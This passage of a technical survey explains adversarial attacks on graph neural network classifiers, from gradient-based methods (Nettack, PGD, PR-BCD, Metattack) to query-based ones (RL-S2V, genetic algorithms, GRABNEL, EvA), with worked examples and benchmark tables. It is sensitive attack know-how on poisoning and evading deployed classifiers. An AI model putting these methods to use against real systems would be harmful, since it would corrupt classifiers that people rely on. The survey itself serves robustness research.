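In the toy classifier the gradient of a single flip has the right sign, but in a GCN it may not. When Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradients of individual edges against the actual change in loss, the two often did not match and sometimes had opposite signs. An attacker who follows a gradient with the wrong sign makes a change that strengthens the correct prediction.

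### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Zügner and colleagues concluded that gradients were unsuitable for choosing which edges to flip, and their attack, Nettack, doesn't use them for this. It simplifies the model enough that the attacker can compute exactly how each flip affects the simplified version.

The simplification is to remove the ReLU from a two-layer GCN. The two weight matrices then merge into one, W, and the scores before the softmax function become

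scores = Â² · X · W

Here X holds the features of all the nodes, and Â is the adjacency matrix with each node joined to itself and each entry divided by √(d(u) · d(v)). The attacker trains this linear surrogate on the original graph and then keeps W fixed. X · W gives each node a fixed score for each class, and the target's final scores are a weighted sum of the scores of nodes up to two steps away. An edge flip changes only the weights in that sum. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each weight in constant time, which makes it practical to try every permitted flip.

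The attack proceeds as follows:

1. List the flips that involve a node the attacker controls and that pass the degree test.
2. Compute the target's margin on the surrogate after each of them.
3. Do the same for permitted changes to features.
4. Make whichever change gives the lowest margin, and start again until the budget runs out.

The degree test fits one power law to the combined degrees of the original and changed graphs, fits a separate power law to each graph, and compares how well the two approaches fit. The usual threshold for concluding that the laws differ is a test statistic of about 3.84, but Zügner and colleagues require it to stay below 0.004. Two graphs whose degrees came from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time. A similar rule for features lets the attacker add a word to a paper only if it tends to occur with words already there. Without the rule, the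 attack inserted "david" into papers about neural networks.

The main experiment used 40 easy, hard and random targets per run, with a budget for each target equal to its degree plus two. The researchers retrained each model on the changed graph, so these are poisoning results. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
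| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Gradient (FGSM, direct) | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

Citeseer is another citation network, and PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs and their links. The budget is large enough for a direct attacker to delete all of the target's edges and still add two, so it isn't surprising that almost no targets on the citation networks were still classified correctly. The gradient attack did nearly as well as Nettack on those networks. Exact scoring made a large difference only on PolBlogs, where the gradient attack did worse than adding random edges. Influencer attacks, which worked through five of the target's neighbours, were much less effective.

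Nettack's scores are exact only for single flips on the surrogate. The attacker still chooses flips greedily and can't undo an early one that combines badly with later ones. Despite these limits, Ngo and colleagues still included Nettack in their 2026 benchmark.

### Averaging the gradient between 0 and 1

Another way to reduce the error is to compute gradients at more than one point. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) also identifies inaccurate gradients as the main problem with applying FGSM to graphs, and replaces them with integrated gradients. This technique was originally used to measure how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. It adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input to the real one.

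If the path changes only one edge, from absent to present, the result can be exact. In the toy classifier, the slope for adding a −1 node shrinks steadily from −0.375 when α is 0 to −0.24 when α is 1. Its average over the interval is −0.3, the true change. This holds for any model whose score changes continuously with α, because adding up a function's slope over an interval gives the total change. In practice the attacker averages the slope at a few points. Five points, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, give −0.287, which is much closer to the true change than −0.375.

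The extra accuracy requires much more computation. The ordinary method gets the gradients of all pairs in one backward pass through the network, but using a separate path for each pair takes several passes per pair, and Cora has 3.7 million pairs. The average also does not account for interactions between flips, because it describes one flip with the rest of the graph held fixed.

### PGD: choosing all the flips together

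*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) adapted projected gradient descent (PGD) from images to edges. PGD adjusts fractional values for all possible edge flips together and converts them to whole flips only at the end, whereas a greedy attacker commits to one flip at a time. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues describe the method in detail in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021).

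Every pair of nodes gets a number P(u,v) between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping it. This is the relaxation. During the search, the model receives a graph in which an absent edge has weight P(u,v) and an existing edge has weight 1 − P(u,v). Each step moves P along the gradient of the loss and then projects it back onto the budget:

P ← Π( P + step size · ∇L )

The projection subtracts the same amount η from every entry and clips the results to the range [0, 1]. The value of η keeps the sum of the entries within the budget Δ, so the expected number of flips is also at most Δ.

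With a budget of 3, a step size of 3, and the negative of the mean as the loss, the attack on the toy classifier starts with all entries at 0. After one gradient step, the entries for adding three nodes with feature −1 as neighbours are 1.125 each, and those for deleting two neighbours with feature 1 are 0.375 each. The three flips that would help the classifier have negative values, which the projection sets to 0. Clipping each 1.125 to 1 would still leave a total of 3.75, which is above the budget, so the projection subtracts 0.225 from each of the five positive entries. The additions end up at 0.9 and the deletions at 0.15, for a total of 3.

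To convert the probabilities back to zeros and ones, the attacker draws random graphs, flipping each edge with its probability, and keeps the best one within the budget. In the example, about 59% of draws contain exactly three flips, and all of these succeed because any three of the five harmful flips are enough. A fifth of the draws contain too few flips to change the label, and another fifth exceed the budget. Five draws therefore produce at least one working attack almost 99% of the time.

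PGD takes interactions between flips into account because it computes each gradient with all the other flips partly in place, so a flip that looked good early on can lose its probability later. There is still a gap between the fractional graph and the whole graphs drawn from it. The fractional graph in the example has a mean of −0.16 and belongs to class B, but a particular draw may not. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this gap during an attack.

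### Attacking graphs too large for memory

PGD stores a number and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues report that such an attack on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, takes around 20 GB of memory. For a graph of 111 million papers, storing just one number per pair would take 49 million GB.

Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), keeps PGD's relaxation, projection and sampling but considers only a random block of pairs at a time:

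1. Draw b pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to 0.
2. Take a gradient step and project onto the budget, for these pairs only.
3. Drop the pairs whose probability is still 0 and draw new ones in their place. If more than half of the pairs have a positive probability, drop the weakest so that half of the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the probabilities of those that remain.

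The extra memory depends on b and not on the size of the graph, but the search covers only a small part of a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes running PR-BCD on a graph of 169,000 papers with blocks of a million pairs, for 200 rounds followed by 50 rounds of fine-tuning. That graph has about 14 billion pairs, so even if every block had contained only new pairs, the attack would have covered only 1.4% of them.

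This works if a graph contains many flips that do about equal harm, so that the attacker doesn't need to find the best ones. The experiments suggest that graphs do contain many such flips. On small graphs, PR-BCD did as well as PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running the attack for longer partly made up for this. A greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) points out that GR-BCD scales even further, because its blocks can be smaller than the budget.

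Geisler and colleagues attacked a graph of 2.4 million products sold on Amazon and lowered accuracy below 60% by changing only about 2% of the edges. A network that ignores the edges reaches about the same accuracy. In the graph of 111 million papers, they attacked single nodes, using a GNN designed for very large graphs and changing at most a quarter as many edges as the target had. About 90% of these attacks succeeded, and the attack fit on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

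They also ran a version of PR-BCD for single nodes against Nettack on Cora-ML, and PR-BCD was slightly stronger for every model and budget. Zügner and colleagues had argued that gradients are too inaccurate for edges, but here an approximate search on the real model beat exact scores on a simplified one. The relaxation probably deserves much of the credit, because it avoids the worst errors of a gradient taken once at the original graph. (EvA, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses no gradients and does more damage than PR-BCD.)

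### Spending the budget on the right nodes

The choice of loss matters little when an attack has only one target, because any loss will work if increasing it lowers that node's margin. In a global attack, thousands of nodes share one budget, and the loss determines which of them the attacker targets. Attacks usually used cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the correct class. Geisler and colleagues noticed that this loss could rise steadily during an attack while accuracy stayed the same or recovered.

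Cross-entropy has no upper bound, and it grows faster as the probability of the correct class falls. An attacker who maximizes it therefore gains most by making wrong predictions more wrong. With a small budget, most of the edge flips can go to nodes that the model misclassified before the attack, where they can't reduce accuracy any further.

The Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 0 ignores misclassified nodes but treats all the others alike. An attacker may therefore spend the whole budget on nodes with large margins and fail to change any of their labels. Geisler and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy restricted to nodes that are still correctly classified. The tanh-margin loss is

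loss = tanh( −margin )

where the margin uses the scores before the softmax function. The tanh function is steep around 0 and almost flat further out, so the nodes closest to the decision boundary count most.

The table shows how quickly each loss rises as a node's margin falls, for a model with two classes.

| Node | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
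| Safely correct (margin 2) | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Barely correct (margin 0.2) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| Already wrong (margin −3) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the node that is already misclassified twice as much weight as the node whose prediction is about to change, while the tanh margin gives it only about a hundredth as much weight as that node.

Masked cross-entropy looks as good as the tanh margin in this table, but it works badly with PGD. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient is zero, so it no longer strengthens the flips responsible. The projection still subtracts η from those flips at every step, until they are too weak and the node returns to its correct class. The attack then has to misclassify the node again, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin still increases slightly as a misclassified node moves further from the boundary, which keeps the flips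 in place. Greedy attacks don't have this problem because their flips are permanent.

The results on Cora-ML show both effects. The budget was 10% of the edges, and the GCN's accuracy before the attack was 82.7%.

| Loss | Accuracy after greedy attack | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

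Replacing cross-entropy with masked cross-entropy increased the accuracy drop from the greedy attack from 9 to 19 points. Replacing the greedy attack with PGD made much less difference, and the greedy attack was stronger when each used its best loss function. GR-BCD with masked cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 62.2%, while PR-BCD with the tanh margin reduced it to 64.5%. Some of the apparent progress from one attack to the next may therefore have been due to the loss function.

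The advantage of the tanh margin is largest for small budgets. With a budget of 1% of the edges, PGD lowered the GCN's accuracy by 1.2 points with cross-entropy and 3.0 points with the tanh margin. But cross-entropy did slightly more damage when Geisler and colleagues took the graphs that PGD had produced for the ordinary GCN at the 10% budget and gave them to three models designed to resist attacks.

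### Metattack and the 2022 study of gradient reliability

The survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits Zügner and Günnemann with the first attack intended to reduce a GNN's overall accuracy. This poisoning attack, Metattack, treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate. The attacker trains a surrogate on the current graph and computes a meta-gradient, which measures how the loss after training would change if an edge had been slightly stronger or weaker during training. The attacker then flips the edge with the largest usable meta-gradient, retrains the surrogate, and repeats until the flip budget is used up. PGD and PR-BCD can also be used for poisoning, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD this way to attack larger graphs.

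In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) found three sources of error in the gradients that attackers rely on.

The gradient changes as an edge's value goes from 0 to 1, as it did in the toy classifier. Liu and colleagues plotted this gradient for four edges in a trained network. The usual method overestimated the average gradient over the interval for three of the edges and underestimated it for the fourth.

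Training also adds randomness to the gradients. The researchers retrained a surrogate 500 times from different random starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. The more damaging edge had an average gradient of about 0.007 and the other about 0.004, but the values varied so much that the less damaging edge could have the larger gradient in a single training run. This matters less in a white-box evasion attack, because the attacker has the exact model and its weights are fixed.

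The third source is noise in the features. On Citeseer, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 made an edge's gradient fluctuate, although changes of that size have little effect on the network's accuracy.

Their attack, AtkSE, has a remedy for each. It uses the ordinary gradient to pick 64 candidate edges, then averages the gradient at five points between 0 and 1 for only those edges, which avoids most of the computation that integrated gradients require. It trains a new surrogate for each flip and carries over part of the gradient from earlier flips. It also averages over five noisy copies of the features. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the attacked graph, with a budget of 5% of the edges. The Metattack results are for Meta-Self, its stronger version.

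| Dataset | No attack | Random flips | Metattack | AtkSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 81.2% | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 82.8% | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 67.8% | 60.4% | 59.5% |
| PolBlogs | 95.4% | 84.0% | 75.8% | 71.5% |

Correcting these errors gained the attack only one to four points here. The gains were smaller against GraphSAGE, another kind of GNN, and on PolBlogs AtkSE did worse than Metattack. Liu and colleagues also removed the remedies one at a time. On Cora with a GCN, accuracy after the attack rose from 73.7% to 74.6% without the averaging between 0 and 1, to 74.5% without the noisy copies, and to 75.2% without the gradients carried over from earlier flips. Random variation between training runs therefore weakened the attack slightly more than the error from treating a whole flip as a tiny change.

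The experiment may understate that second error, because AtkSE still uses the ordinary gradient to choose its 64 candidates. If the gradient of a harmful flip has the wrong sign at the original graph, the attack discards that flip before averaging.

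## Searching for edge changes without gradients, 2018 to 2026

An attacker can avoid the errors of a gradient by flipping whole edges and observing the classifier's output. Each result is exact, and the attacker doesn't need the model's parameters. But Cora has about 8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of three flips, and testing each set takes a query, so these attacks differ mainly in how they choose which sets to test.

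### Learning a policy for flipping edges

Dai and colleagues published two such attacks in 2018 alongside GradArgmax. The first, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Each action flips one edge, and the state is the partly changed graph together with the target. After a fixed number of flips, the attacker receives a reward of 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Earlier flips bring no reward, so the attacker only needs to see the final label.

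The method learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the final reward for making flip a in state s and choosing well from then on. The attacker makes the flip with the highest Q. On Cora this would require 3.7 million values for every flip, so Dai and colleagues split the choice of an edge into two choices of a node:

Q₁(s, u) = the maximum of Q₂(s, u, v) over all v

Q₂(s, u, v) = the final reward if this is the last flip, and otherwise the maximum of Q₁(s′, u′) over all u′

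Here s′ is the graph after the attacker flips the edge between u and v. The value of a node is the value of the best flip that includes it, so if the estimates are accurate, choosing the best first node and then the best second node gives the best flip overall. The attacker scores 2,708 nodes twice, for a total of 5,416 values. For a graph of n nodes, the number of values grows with n instead of n².

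Q₁ and Q₂ are themselves graph neural networks. Dai and colleagues trained one pair on many graphs at once, and the resulting policy also works on graphs for which the attacker can't query the classifier. In a test on counting connected components, RL-S2V reduced a five-layer classifier's accuracy on new graphs of 40 to 50 nodes from 98.7% to 44.7% without any queries, while random changes reduced it to 87.3%. The classifier therefore makes similar mistakes on different graphs. The policy transferred less well to papers in Cora, where it could delete one edge near each target. Accuracy on the new targets fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best deletions, found by exhaustive search, lowered it to 70.8%.

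### Breeding sets of flips

The second attack is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate graphs, each a changed version of the original, and repeats these steps:

1. Query the classifier on every candidate and compute the loss, which serves as the candidate's fitness.
2. Select the fittest candidates as parents.
3. Combine pairs of parents. An edge that both parents have stays, and an edge that only one has stays at random.
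4. Mutate some flips by replacing one of the two nodes with another.

The toy classifier shows why combining candidates can help. Suppose one parent connects two −1 nodes to the target, which lowers the mean, but wastes its third flip on connecting a node with feature 1. The mean is then 1/7 and the label is still A. The other parent deletes a neighbour with feature 1 and connects the third −1 node, but wastes a flip on deleting the neighbour with feature −1. Its mean is 1/3. A child that connects the first parent's two −1 nodes and deletes the second parent's feature-1 neighbour has a mean of −0.2, so the label changes to B.

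Dai and colleagues used 100 candidates and ten rounds, or about 1,000 queries per graph. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers with two to five layers on the component-counting task, for graphs of 40 to 50 nodes.

| Attack | Needs | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Random changes | Nothing | 73.6% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
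| GradArgmax | Gradients | 73.9% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| RL-S2V | Labels | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 49.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | Scores | 59.5% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 42.5% |

The genetic algorithm reduced accuracy more than RL-S2V in all 12 combinations of graph size and depth that Dai and colleagues tested, by between 0.6 and 7 percentage points, but it needs the classifier's scores and RL-S2V does not. On node classification, neither was consistently better. Both reduced accuracy on Cora to 71.2%, almost the same as GradArgmax, but only one deletion was allowed, so the methods' results could not differ much.

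Later work on global attacks nevertheless relied mostly on gradients. Akhondzadeh and colleagues think the genetic algorithm fell behind because of its loss function and mutations, and they later replaced both.

### Using fewer queries

A thousand queries for one graph may still be too many for an outside attacker. The cheapest alternative is to use only the graph's structure. Ma, Ding and Mei published an attack of this kind in 2020 that uses neither the model's gradients nor its predictions. It changes node features rather than edges, and it chooses which nodes to change by an importance score similar to Google's PageRank:

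importance(v) = Σ over u of the probability that a random walk from u ends at v

The walk has as many steps as the network has layers. A network that averages over neighbours spreads information roughly as a random walk moves between nodes, so the score approximates the average effect of v's features and can be computed without inspecting the model. In the toy graph, if the three neighbours have no other edges and a walk can also stay in place, the target's score is 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75 and each neighbour's is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Changing the target's own features would therefore affect the graph most.

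Ma, Ding and Mei found that changing the highest-scoring nodes greatly increased the loss but caused few new errors. These nodes often influence the same parts of the graph, so changing a second one mostly raises the loss on nodes that are already misclassified. Their final method therefore picks nodes one at a time and adjusts the remaining scores after each choice. Geisler and colleagues later described the same mismatch between loss and errors for cross-entropy.

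*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea behind the Bayes attack on images to classifiers that label whole graphs. Its attack, GRABNEL, fits a statistical model to the answers from past queries and uses it to choose the next query. GRABNEL needs the classifier's scores. It describes each changed graph with features from the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure, which gives every node a label, repeatedly replaces each node's label with a code for that label and its neighbours' labels, and counts how often each code occurs.

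For example, take a path of three nodes that all start with the same label. After one round, the two end nodes have the code for "one neighbour" and the middle node has the code for "two neighbours", so the counts are 2 and 1. Joining the ends makes a triangle, and the counts become 0 and 3. Computing these counts requires no training, so the attacker only has to learn how they relate to the attack's success. GRABNEL does this with a linear regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. There are often more distinct codes than past queries, so the regression initially assumes that most codes have little effect.

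The attack then proceeds one flip at a time:

1. Search for a flip that the regression predicts to be harmful, or about which it is very uncertain.
2. Query the classifier on the graph with that flip, and update the regression.
3. After about 40 queries without a success, keep the most harmful flip found so far and start looking for the next one.

For the first step, Wan and colleagues adapt Dai and colleagues' genetic algorithm. The algorithm normally needs many queries, but here it evaluates its candidates on the regression, which requires no queries. A later flip can also undo an earlier one, which isn't possible in Nettack.

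In the main experiments, the attacker could flip up to 0.03 × n² edges in a graph of n nodes and make 40 queries per permitted flip, up to 20,000 per graph. For a graph of 40 nodes, that is 48 flips and 1,920 queries. The table shows what share of a GCN's correct classifications each attack turned into errors, calculated from the GCN's average accuracy before and after the attack. IMDB-M contains networks of actors, PROTEINS contains protein structures, and COLLAB contains networks of scientific collaborators.

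| Attack | IMDB-M | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 6% | 73% | 16% |
| Genetic algorithm | 5% | 79% | 26% |
| Gradient (white-box) | 22% | 29% | 54% |
| GRABNEL | 10% | 85% | 56% |

GRABNEL was the best gradient-free attack on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on COLLAB, which has larger graphs. Random search and the genetic algorithm succeeded there mostly on graphs that were already close to the decision boundary. The budget on PROTEINS seems too large to distinguish the methods. A protein graph of 40 nodes has roughly 75 edges, so 48 flips can change most of its structure, and even random search succeeds on 73% of the graphs.

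At very low query counts, random search and the genetic algorithm did better than GRABNEL because they used the whole flip budget from the start. GRABNEL adds a flip only when it has failed with fewer, so its successful attacks change less of the graph. Part of its advantage comes from working one flip at a time. When Wan and colleagues removed the regression and chose each flip at random from those tried, the final success rate was still very high on some tasks, but this version needed more queries and more flips.

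They also found that harmful flips tend to lie close together and often share a node. Requiring new edges to join nodes at most two steps apart hardly weakened the attack on PROTEINS. This clustering could help later attackers narrow their search, but the method may partly cause it, because GRABNEL's mutations keep one end of a successful flip and change the other.

In 2022 Wang, Li and Zhou treated the choice of flips as a bandit problem, named after the slot machines in which a gambler learns the payout only of the machine just played. The attacker learns the loss only for the graph just submitted. They proved a limit on the regret, which is the total amount by which the attacker's choices fall short of the best fixed choice. After T queries on a graph with N nodes, it grows at most in proportion to

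√N · T^(3/4)

The average shortfall per query is therefore at most proportional to √N / T^(1/4), which goes to zero as the number of queries T grows. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many queries. For Cora, with a constant of 1, the bound only drops to 1 after about 7.3 million queries. The theorem guarantees that the search makes progress but is little help in predicting how well an attack would do with a few thousand queries.

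### EvA: accuracy as the measure of fitness

EvA returns to the genetic algorithm and is mainly a global attack, meant to make a classifier mislabel as many nodes as possible. It numbers every pair of nodes from 1 to n(n − 1)/2 and stores each candidate as a list of Δ pairs to flip, where Δ is the budget. The list needs only Δ entries per candidate, compared with n² for a table of all pairs, and it can't exceed the budget. It may contain the same number twice, in which case the attack makes fewer flips than the budget allows.

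To choose a parent, EvA draws two candidates at random and takes the fitter one. It then cuts the lists of two parents at 30 random places and builds the child from alternating pieces. Finally, it gives each number in the child a 1% chance of being replaced.

The most important change in EvA is to the fitness function. The 2018 algorithm used cross-entropy, but EvA uses the classifier's accuracy on the attacked nodes, with lower accuracy giving a candidate higher fitness. Gradient attacks can't do this because accuracy doesn't change when an edge's weight changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. EvA can because its search doesn't need gradients. Making a wrong prediction more wrong also doesn't increase a candidate's fitness. Accuracy depends only on the predicted classes, so this version of EvA is a label-only attack, although the attacker has to know the correct labels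 or treat the original predictions as correct.

Mutation also focuses on useful changes. Each new flip must involve an attacked node, and in the final version of the method that node must still be correctly classified. The other end can be any node, even one that is already misclassified, because it may help cause others to be misclassified. Akhondzadeh and colleagues call this adaptive targeted mutation. With a test set of 281 of Cora-ML's 2,810 papers, about 750,000 of the 3.9 million possible pairs include an attacked paper.

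Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that EvA lowered accuracy by an average of about 11 percentage points more than the best earlier attack, a figure they report in both their 2025 preprint and the version published at ICLR in 2026. The table, based on the preprint, shows the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attack. The test nodes were absent during training, and budgets are shares of the edges that touch the attacked nodes. PR-BCD, the gradient attack that works on random blocks of edges, used the tanh-margin loss.

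| Attack | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 73.2% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 52.7% |
| Basic genetic search | 80.3% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 75.1% |
| With adaptive targeted mutation | 76.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| With accuracy as fitness | 69.4% | 54.0% | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| EvA (both changes) | 69.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the fitness function. At a budget of 5%, it lowers accuracy by 25 points compared with the basic search, and adding the new mutation lowers it by only one more. The mutation matters more at 10%, where it adds six points. By then about half of the papers are misclassified, so a mutation that ignores this wastes many of its flips on them. (It isn't clear which row stands for the 2018 algorithm. The preprint's separate comparison with Dai and colleagues gives the third row's numbers as theirs.)

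PR-BCD's loss function was designed to avoid wasting flips on misclassified nodes, so EvA must outperform it for another reason too. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a margin-based loss instead of accuracy as EvA's fitness function, the attack did only slightly worse. They suspect that PR-BCD gets stuck at solutions that small steps can't improve, while the genetic algorithm keeps exploring. Both attacks mostly add edges to nodes with few neighbours, but EvA uses more of its budget on nodes with many neighbours or large margins.

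EvA's lead over PR-BCD depends on the setting. On Cora-ML with a budget of 1%, EvA reduced the GCN's accuracy to 74.8% and PR-BCD reduced it to 76.4%. Against a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, EvA reduced accuracy to 9.4% with a budget of 15%, compared with 39.9% for PR-BCD. On a network of computer products sold on Amazon, EvA was four points ahead at 1% but only two at 10%, with a standard deviation of nearly four. In the transductive setting, where the GCN had the test nodes available during training, the two attacks were within two points on Cora-ML at 15%, and PR-BCD did slightly more damage at 20%.

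Results are also mixed when no node's degree may grow by more than half. To respect this limit, EvA ranks flips by how many candidates in the population contain them and keeps the most common ones that the limit allows. LR-BCD, by Gosch and colleagues, is a version of PR-BCD with the same limit. On Cora-ML with a budget of 5%, EvA reduced the GCN's accuracy to 60.2% and LR-BCD reduced it to 71.1%. On PubMed, however, LR-BCD lowered accuracy more at the larger budgets. With a budget of 15%, accuracy was 56.8% after LR-BCD and 61.0% after EvA.

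### Divide and conquer on larger graphs

Storing candidates as lists solves the memory problem on a large graph, but the search remains hard. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, EvA divides the attacked nodes into groups and attacks them one group at a time. Each group gets a share of the budget in proportion to its edges, and each search starts from the graph as modified by the earlier searches.

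With M possible flips and a budget Δ, there are M^Δ possible lists. Dividing the budget into Δ₁ and Δ₂ leaves far fewer, M^Δ₁ + M^Δ₂. If M is a million and the budget is 10, two equal groups reduce the number from 10⁶⁰ to 2 × 10³⁰. But the search for one group can't account for how its flips will combine with those for the next. Dividing the nodes brought no benefit on Cora-ML, where the full search already works well. It made a large difference on Ogbn-Arxiv, where the GCN's accuracy was 70.5% before the attack.

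| Attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 genetic algorithm, stored as lists | 69.8% | 69.6% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| EvA, all nodes together | 66.9% | 66.8% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| EvA, divided into groups | 61.1% | 56.3% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

The 2018 algorithm ran out of memory without the lists. In the second row, doubling the budget from 1% to 2% lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, which suggests that good flips remained but EvA did not find them. At a 1% budget, this version was also slightly weaker than PR-BCD, which reduced accuracy to 66.3%.

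Dividing the nodes also works outside genetic algorithms. It strengthened PR-BCD considerably, and by much more than increasing its block from three to ten million pairs did. EvA was still ahead when both attacks divided the nodes, but comparing divided EvA with ordinary PR-BCD would overstate the advantage of searching without gradients.

A budget of 10% is also a lot of edges on a graph of this size. In a more realistic test, the attacker could use only 1,000 randomly chosen nodes, like someone who has bought 1,000 accounts on a social network, to change the labels of 1,500 others. With a budget of 1%, accuracy was 59.3% after EvA and 64.9% after PR-BCD. At 5%, the gap was less than a percentage point.

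### Why a single target requires scores

With 281 attacked nodes, accuracy can take 282 values, and a candidate that gets one more node misclassified scores better than its rivals. With one attacked node it can take only two. The toy classifier has 56 possible sets of three flips, and 46 of them leave the label at A. These include 30 sets with two harmful flips, which need only one replacement to succeed, and one set with none. Accuracy rates all 46 the same, so the selection of parents is random and the genetic algorithm is no better than guessing. (Guessing would work in the toy example, but hardly on Cora.)

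RL-S2V also receives only a right-or-wrong label for each target, but it trains on many targets, so chance successes on some can guide its choices on others. EvA starts each attack from scratch, so for a single target Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced accuracy with the tanh margin. In the toy example, a set with two harmful flips now ranks above one with none. Computing the margin requires the classifier's scores, which makes this version of EvA a score-based attack.

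They tested this version on Cora-ML, allowing one to ten flips per target and stopping when the label changed. Even with ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA failed on two. PR-BCD did better with one flip, and EvA did better with two or more. A genetic algorithm has nothing to combine when only one flip is allowed, while a gradient gives at least a rough ranking of all possible flips. Interactions between flips matter more with larger budgets, and EvA measures them directly because it always tests the complete set.

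### The cost of half a million candidates

In its standard configuration, EvA runs for 500 rounds with 1,024 candidates in each, so one attack evaluates 512,000 changed graphs. That is about 1,800 evaluations for each of the 281 test papers in Cora-ML, but an outside attacker would still have to submit all 512,000 graphs, because each evaluation requires a changed version of the whole graph. GRABNEL's limit was 20,000 queries per graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede that so many passes through the model can be unrealistic in some attack scenarios, and leave a version with fewer queries to future work.

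Running EvA takes modest computation for someone who has a copy of the model. EvA can join many candidates into one large graph, with no edges between them, so the network processes them all in a single pass. On small graphs, a whole round fits into one pass on a graphics card. On PubMed, EvA and PR-BCD did about equally well when both ran for less than a minute. EvA kept improving with more time or a larger population, while PR-BCD hardly benefited from more steps or larger blocks.

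EvA therefore needs little information about the model but must query it many times. This suits a developer who wants to know how badly a classifier can fail, even when the classifier's gradients are misleading or don't exist. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used EvA to attack robustness certificates and conformal prediction, which outputs a set of likely labels instead of one.

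## Following the decision boundary of a graph classifier with labels alone, from 2021

An attacker must make at least three of the eight possible flips to change the toy classifier's label. There are 8 ways to make one flip and 28 ways to make two, so an attacker who sees only labels and tries single flips, then pairs, gets the same answer 36 times before a different one is possible.

Label-only attacks on images start from an image that the model already gets wrong and measure the distance to the decision boundary. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to classifiers that label whole graphs. RL-S2V, a reinforcement-learning attack from 2018, also needs only labels, but it learns a policy instead of measuring distance.

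### Turning flips into a distance

The attacker gives every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 and collects these numbers in a vector Θ. Before each query, the attacker flips every pair whose number is at least 0.5 and leaves the others alone. PGD feeds fractional edges to the model during its search, but here the fractions stay with the attacker and the classifier only ever receives whole edges. The threshold and the classifier together behave like the decision trees that Cheng and colleagues attacked with their image method. Their input can vary continuously although the output jumps, so the distance g from the image attacks still makes sense:

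g(Θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which the graph given by λ · Θ/‖Θ‖ gets a different label

As λ grows, pairs flip one after another, in descending order of their entries in Θ. A direction therefore ranks the flips, and the label changes at some point down the ranking.

Suppose the direction has entries of 0.7 and 0.5 for connecting two nodes with feature −1 to the toy target, 0.4 for connecting a node with feature 1 (a wasted flip), 0.3 for connecting the third node with feature −1, and 0.1 for deleting a neighbour with feature 1. As the flips switch on in that order, the sum of the features goes from 2 to 1, 0, 1, 0 and finally −1. The label changes only at the fifth flip, at a distance of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The table shows the effect of raising the last entry and rescaling the direction to length 1.

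| Entry for the deletion | Distance g | Flips at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 2.54 | 5 |
| 0.35 | 1.76 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 1.21 | 3 |

The first three rows need the same five flips, but g falls steadily, so the attacker knows to keep raising the entry. In the last row, the deletion now ranks above the wasted flip, and three flips are enough.

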